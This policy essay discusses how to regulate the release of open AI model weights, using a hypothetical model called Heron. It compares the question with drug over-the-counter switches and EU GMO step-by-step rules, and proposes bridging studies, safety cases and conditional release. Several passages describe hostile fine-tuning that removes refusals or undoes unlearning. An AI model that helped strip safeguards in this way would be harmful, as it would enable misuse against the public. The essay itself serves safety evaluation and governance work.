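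An earlier actual-use study of lovastatin was also flawed, because it kept some of the supervision that over-the-counter sale would remove. MDedge's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch* reports that many participants had relied on a doctor's advice to decide whether to take the drug, and that most FDA advisers did not expect ordinary buyers to do the same. A test of open weights would repeat this mistake if the organisers screened the testers' training data or left the API's filters on.

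The FDA could accept a flawed study of Opill because the likely harm was small and the benefit large. For Heron, the assumed harm is large and the benefit small, so a regulator should be much less willing to accept a flawed test.

The comparison with drugs fails in two ways. First, a company can recall a drug and stop making it, and the tablets already sold run out, but a developer cannot recall open weights or stop others from copying them. Second, the consumer studies mostly measure honest mistakes. The FDA does look for a low potential for misuse and abuse, but lovastatin's buyers were not going to modify the drug and give away unlimited copies, as people can with open weights.

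### Genetically modified organisms, step by step

Genetically modified organisms resemble published weights more closely because they can reproduce and cross borders. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) states that the effects of releasing them may be irreversible. Its preamble sets out a "step by step" principle, under which containment decreases and the scale of release increases only if evaluation of the earlier steps supports going further. A new crop might move from a greenhouse to a field trial and then to the market.

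| Step | What the applicant must provide | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial | A technical file on the organism and site, an environmental risk assessment, and plans for monitoring and emergencies | Answers within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for information it has requested |
| After the trial | A report on any risks to health or the environment | Uses the results to judge the next step |
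| Sale | Data from earlier releases, a new risk assessment, a monitoring plan and proposed labels | Consents for at most ten years, or refuses |

The applicant cannot start a trial or sale without written consent, so an authority's silence does not count as approval. The risk assessment must compare the modified organism with the unmodified one, cover delayed and indirect effects, and include harms even if they are unlikely.

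The directive also limits what a clean record can prove. According to von Kries and Winter, in *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle*, an applicant cannot avoid a test merely by saying that nobody noticed any harm at an earlier step. The earlier step must have tested for that particular harm. The authority also may not leave a well-founded concern to be checked by monitoring after approval. By these rules, neither Heron's clean year nor a promise to watch for misuse after publication could replace a fine-tuning test.

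Von Kries and Winter also found that EU authorities cannot order a test at one step solely to produce information for the next, although they can refuse the next step if the information is missing. A law on weights could close this gap by requiring the developer to agree on a test plan when it launches the API. The period of API access would then produce evidence about open weights instead of more evidence about hosting.

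The EU has since decided to exempt some gene-edited plants from the full procedure. From July 2028, these plants will need only a verification procedure before the law treats them like conventional plants, according to the European Commission. Lawmakers could similarly exempt AI models that are too weak to be dangerous.

The comparison fails because a field trial studies roughly the organism that farmers will later grow. Genes can spread or mutate, and the directive requires applicants to consider this, but no hostile user is trying to make the crop more harmful. Heron's testers have to consider how hostile users could modify it, so a larger trial of the unmodified model would not be enough.

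### Bridging studies for weights

A bridging study reproduces the conditions of the next release tier before the developer opens that tier. For open weights, this means letting outsiders train and alter the model while the developer still controls every copy.

One way to test a model between the two stages is to invite outside teams to a secure facility. They bring their own data and methods, the model runs on machines with no internet connection, and no file leaves the building. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer. The facility could give each team the budget of one of these groups, which would show how much money and skill a dangerous modification takes.

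The developer could instead lend the weights to vetted researchers to use on their own machines. More people could then study the model, using tools that a facility might not have. But each loan adds another place from which the weights could leak. Tse and colleagues describe fingerprints that can help trace altered models to their source. Putting a different fingerprint in each loaned copy might identify who leaked it, though it would not undo the leak.

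A third option is a contest with a prize for whoever gets the most harmful ability out of the model. Entrants with only API access would be testing the hosted model again, so they should submit training data and code for the organiser to run in a secure facility. They would receive a score but not the trained model, and the organiser would keep the winning submission secret.

The costs and leak risks below are rough assumptions for a model like Heron. They exclude the cost of building the facility.

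| Study | Cost | Chance of a leak | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams in a facility | $8 million | 1% | Methods that the invited teams do not know |
| Loans to 20 institutions | $4 million | 18% | Harmful training that researchers would refuse to do |
| Contest with 100 entries | $3 million | 1% | Attackers who would rather keep their methods |

The facility's cost is based on an assumed $1 million of computing and $600,000 of staff time for each team. The loans cost $200,000 per institution, and the contest costs $1 million in prizes plus $20,000 to run each entry. If each of the 20 institutions has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

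A leak would cause the harm of publication without most of the benefit, because hospitals would not use stolen weights. With a 10% risk of losing 100 units, a leak of Heron would lose 10 units on average. An 18% chance of a leak therefore means an average loss of 1.8 units, a large part of the 4.1 units gained by testing first, while a 1% chance means a loss of only 0.1. A regulator should start with a facility or a contest, and allow loans only after those tests have lowered the estimated risk.

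All three studies are also small and short compared with open release. By early 2026, people were publishing more than 300 new models with refusals removed each month. A few teams working for three months cannot try everything that these people will try over several years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering, so even a good bridging study needs a safety margin.

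Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 had some features of a bridging study. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company restricted sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners and published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Finding flaws that defenders can fix is a benefit in itself. A full bridging study would also have let the partners fine-tune the model, and Tse and colleagues do not mention them doing so.

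### How a safety case works

A regulator who receives all this evidence needs to know what each item is supposed to prove. Nuclear, aviation and railway companies organise such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. AISI explains that a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links them. Since a safety case covers a particular use, a good one for offering Heron through an API does not show that publishing its weights would be acceptably safe.

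*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how to build a safety case for hacking. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable hacking risk, which is too broad to test directly. The developer breaks it down into particular threats, such as an amateur using the model to attack a power company. It then replaces each threat with tasks that testers can measure, and claims that an amateur using the model does no better on them than a benchmark, such as an apprentice security specialist's performance.

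Every step depends on an assumption that the developer has to state and defend. Breaking down the claim works only if the list of threats is complete, and replacing a threat with test tasks works only if the tasks resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason why the evidence might not support a claim. For example, the model might fail the tasks only because testers gave it poor tools. The developer can try to rebut this by repeating the tasks with better tools, but if the score then rises above the benchmark, the claim fails.

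The template needs to change for open weights. It deals with unfamiliar kinds of attack by requiring the developer to monitor for them, revise the safety case and respond effectively. The developer of an open model can do the first two, but it cannot respond by withdrawing the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight and a more future-proof risk assessment.

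They also avoid numerical risk limits because they think nobody can yet evaluate such limits reliably. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases (2025)* likewise finds it hard to express confidence as a number, but adds that trying to can improve the case. The attempt makes people say how much they rely on each item. A regulator can use numbers for that purpose without treating the final figure as a measurement.

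### A safety case for Heron

Heron's developer wants to show that publishing the weights has less than a 4.8% chance of enabling serious misuse. Its evidence is a year of hosted access without incident, adversarial fine-tuning tests, a bridging study in a secure facility, and a comparison with the open model that gives similar help in biology.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Finding that would defeat the claim |
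|---|---|---|
| Clean hosted year | People seldom manage common misuse, such as fraud, with Heron as shipped | Seeded tests show that monitoring misses most fraud |
| Fine-tuning tests | Heron lacks dangerous hacking ability even after $1 million of hostile training | Its score is still rising at the highest budget |
| Bridging study | Outsiders with their own methods can get no more out of Heron than the developer's testers did | One outside team gets a much higher score |
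| Comparison | Heron gives attackers little help in biology that they cannot already get | Heron runs on much cheaper hardware than the other model |

The developer can't claim that Heron lacks dangerous ability in biology, because the fine-tuning tests showed otherwise. This part of the case therefore depends on the comparison. If the comparison fails, good results on fraud and hacking cannot make up for it.

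Suppose, as before, that 4 points of the 10% starting estimate come from misuse of Heron as shipped and 6 from misuse after fine-tuning. Of 1,000 models like Heron, 40 are then dangerous as shipped, 60 are dangerous after fine-tuning and 900 are safe. Assume that safe models always pass, and that each item works as follows:

1. The hosted year exposes half of the 40, because it catches most fraud but few rare attacks. That leaves 80 dangerous models, and the risk falls to 80/980, or 8.2%.
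2. The developer's fine-tuning tests, including the comparison in biology, expose half of the 60. That leaves 50 dangerous models and a risk of 50/950, or 5.3%.
3. The bridging study exposes half of the 30 that the developer's tests missed. That leaves 35 dangerous models and a risk of 35/935, or 3.7%.

The case succeeds only because it includes all three steps. Without the bridging study, the risk would be 5.3%, and without the hosted record it would be 5.8%. The record is useful here because the developer relies on it only for misuse that could have occurred on the API. A developer with few logs could try to replace the record with direct tests of how much the shipped model helps with fraud.

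### When two passes count as one

The third step assumes that the bridging study can find dangers the developer's tests missed. Suppose the outside teams used the developer's biology questions, and those questions tested textbook knowledge but not practical laboratory skill. The outside teams would then miss the same 30 models, and the risk would stay at 5.3%. Heron would fail even though every item in its file was favourable. The comparison with the other open model would have the same weakness, because two models can score equally on textbook questions while one is much better at fixing a failed experiment.

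Tests can also share training data, software, assumptions about the attacker's budget, or a sponsor who wants a low score. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes using language models as a panel of experts to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but ten copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

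A regulator can measure how much two testing teams' errors overlap by giving both teams the same 20 models with hidden dangerous abilities. Suppose each team detects the abilities in ten models. If their errors are independent, about five models will get past both teams. If both miss the same ten, the second team has added nothing, and the regulator should count the two results as one. It should then pay for a test that differs where the first was weak, such as one with practical laboratory questions that neither team has seen.

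### Answers between yes and no

A regulator that arrives at 5.3% can choose something between publication and refusal. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for open release, a red zone for suspension and a yellow zone in between, which allows options such as access for vetted researchers or continued hosting while the developer evaluates the weights. Three intermediate options would suit Heron.

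When the regulator requests more evidence, it should name the unsupported claim and the result that would settle it. For Heron, it could order a second bridging study with practical laboratory questions. Without a deadline, this process can take years. The FDA had been reviewing over-the-counter lovastatin since 1999 when advisers rejected it in 2007, and Opill's label took seven years and 14 consumer studies, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2023). An AI regulator should ask once for everything it needs and decide within months.

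The developer could make a partial release, either by publishing a smaller version of Heron that passes its own tests or by letting approved hospitals download the full model. If 50 hospitals use the full model for a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. At a 5.3% risk, a leak would cause an average loss of about 5.3 units, so the expected loss is about 2.1 units. If the hospitals gain 3 of the 5 units of benefit from publication, giving them access has a net benefit of about 0.9 units, whereas full publication has a net loss of about 0.5.

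This result depends on keeping the leak risk low. The risk would rise to about 63% over two years, so the regulator should use the first year to resolve the doubt about biology. Admitting more users would also raise the risk. A hospital could instead run Heron in sealed hardware, which would keep patients' data in the building and make the weights harder to copy.

American drug regulation now allows a partial release too. In December 2024, the FDA issued a rule that lets companies sell some drugs without a prescription if customers meet an extra condition, such as completing a questionnaire. A questionnaire could help honest customers choose the right drug. But requiring one before a model download would do little to stop someone willing to lie, and anyone who got the weights from a friend would never see it.

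The developer could modify Heron before releasing its weights, much as the FDA had Opill's maker add messages to the packaging after too few people understood two of the label's warnings. Modifying Heron is harder, because fine-tuning can often undo training that makes a model forget virology. Retraining it from scratch on filtered data would probably be harder to undo, but would cost far more.

If Heron were modified, the developer would also have to repeat the fine-tuning tests and the bridging study, because they measured what people could get out of the old weights. The hosted record on fraud might still be relevant, but before relying on it the developer would have to show that the new version performed similarly on fraud tasks.

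### Conditions that do not reach the copies

A regulator might also approve publication with conditions. Under the EU directive, consent for a modified organism expires after at most ten years, the company must monitor the organism's effects, and a country that learns of a new risk can provisionally ban its sale or use. These conditions can be enforced to some extent for a crop because the company sells new seed and farmers plant it in fields that inspectors can visit.

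If consent to publish Heron expired, the developer would have to take down its own download page, but people who already had a copy could keep using it without knowing the consent had ended.

A licence can impose some conditions on users, but mainly on companies that a court can reach. Under the GLM-5.3 licence, a company that offers the model as a service must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if its group has revenue above $10 billion in twelve months. A large cloud provider has good reason to comply. The condition does not cover a small criminal service, which would probably ignore it even if it applied.

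Conditions on the developer's conduct can still be useful. The regulator could require the developer to test the published weights against new attack methods, search public sites for dangerous versions, warn defenders and report what it finds. Tse and colleagues note that if the developer discovers the model was too dangerous to publish, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem. For Heron, that could mean asking hosting sites to remove altered copies and DNA suppliers to tighten their checks.

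A developer's promise to ban abusers or update its filters should not lower the regulator's estimate of the risk, since neither measure affects the published copies.
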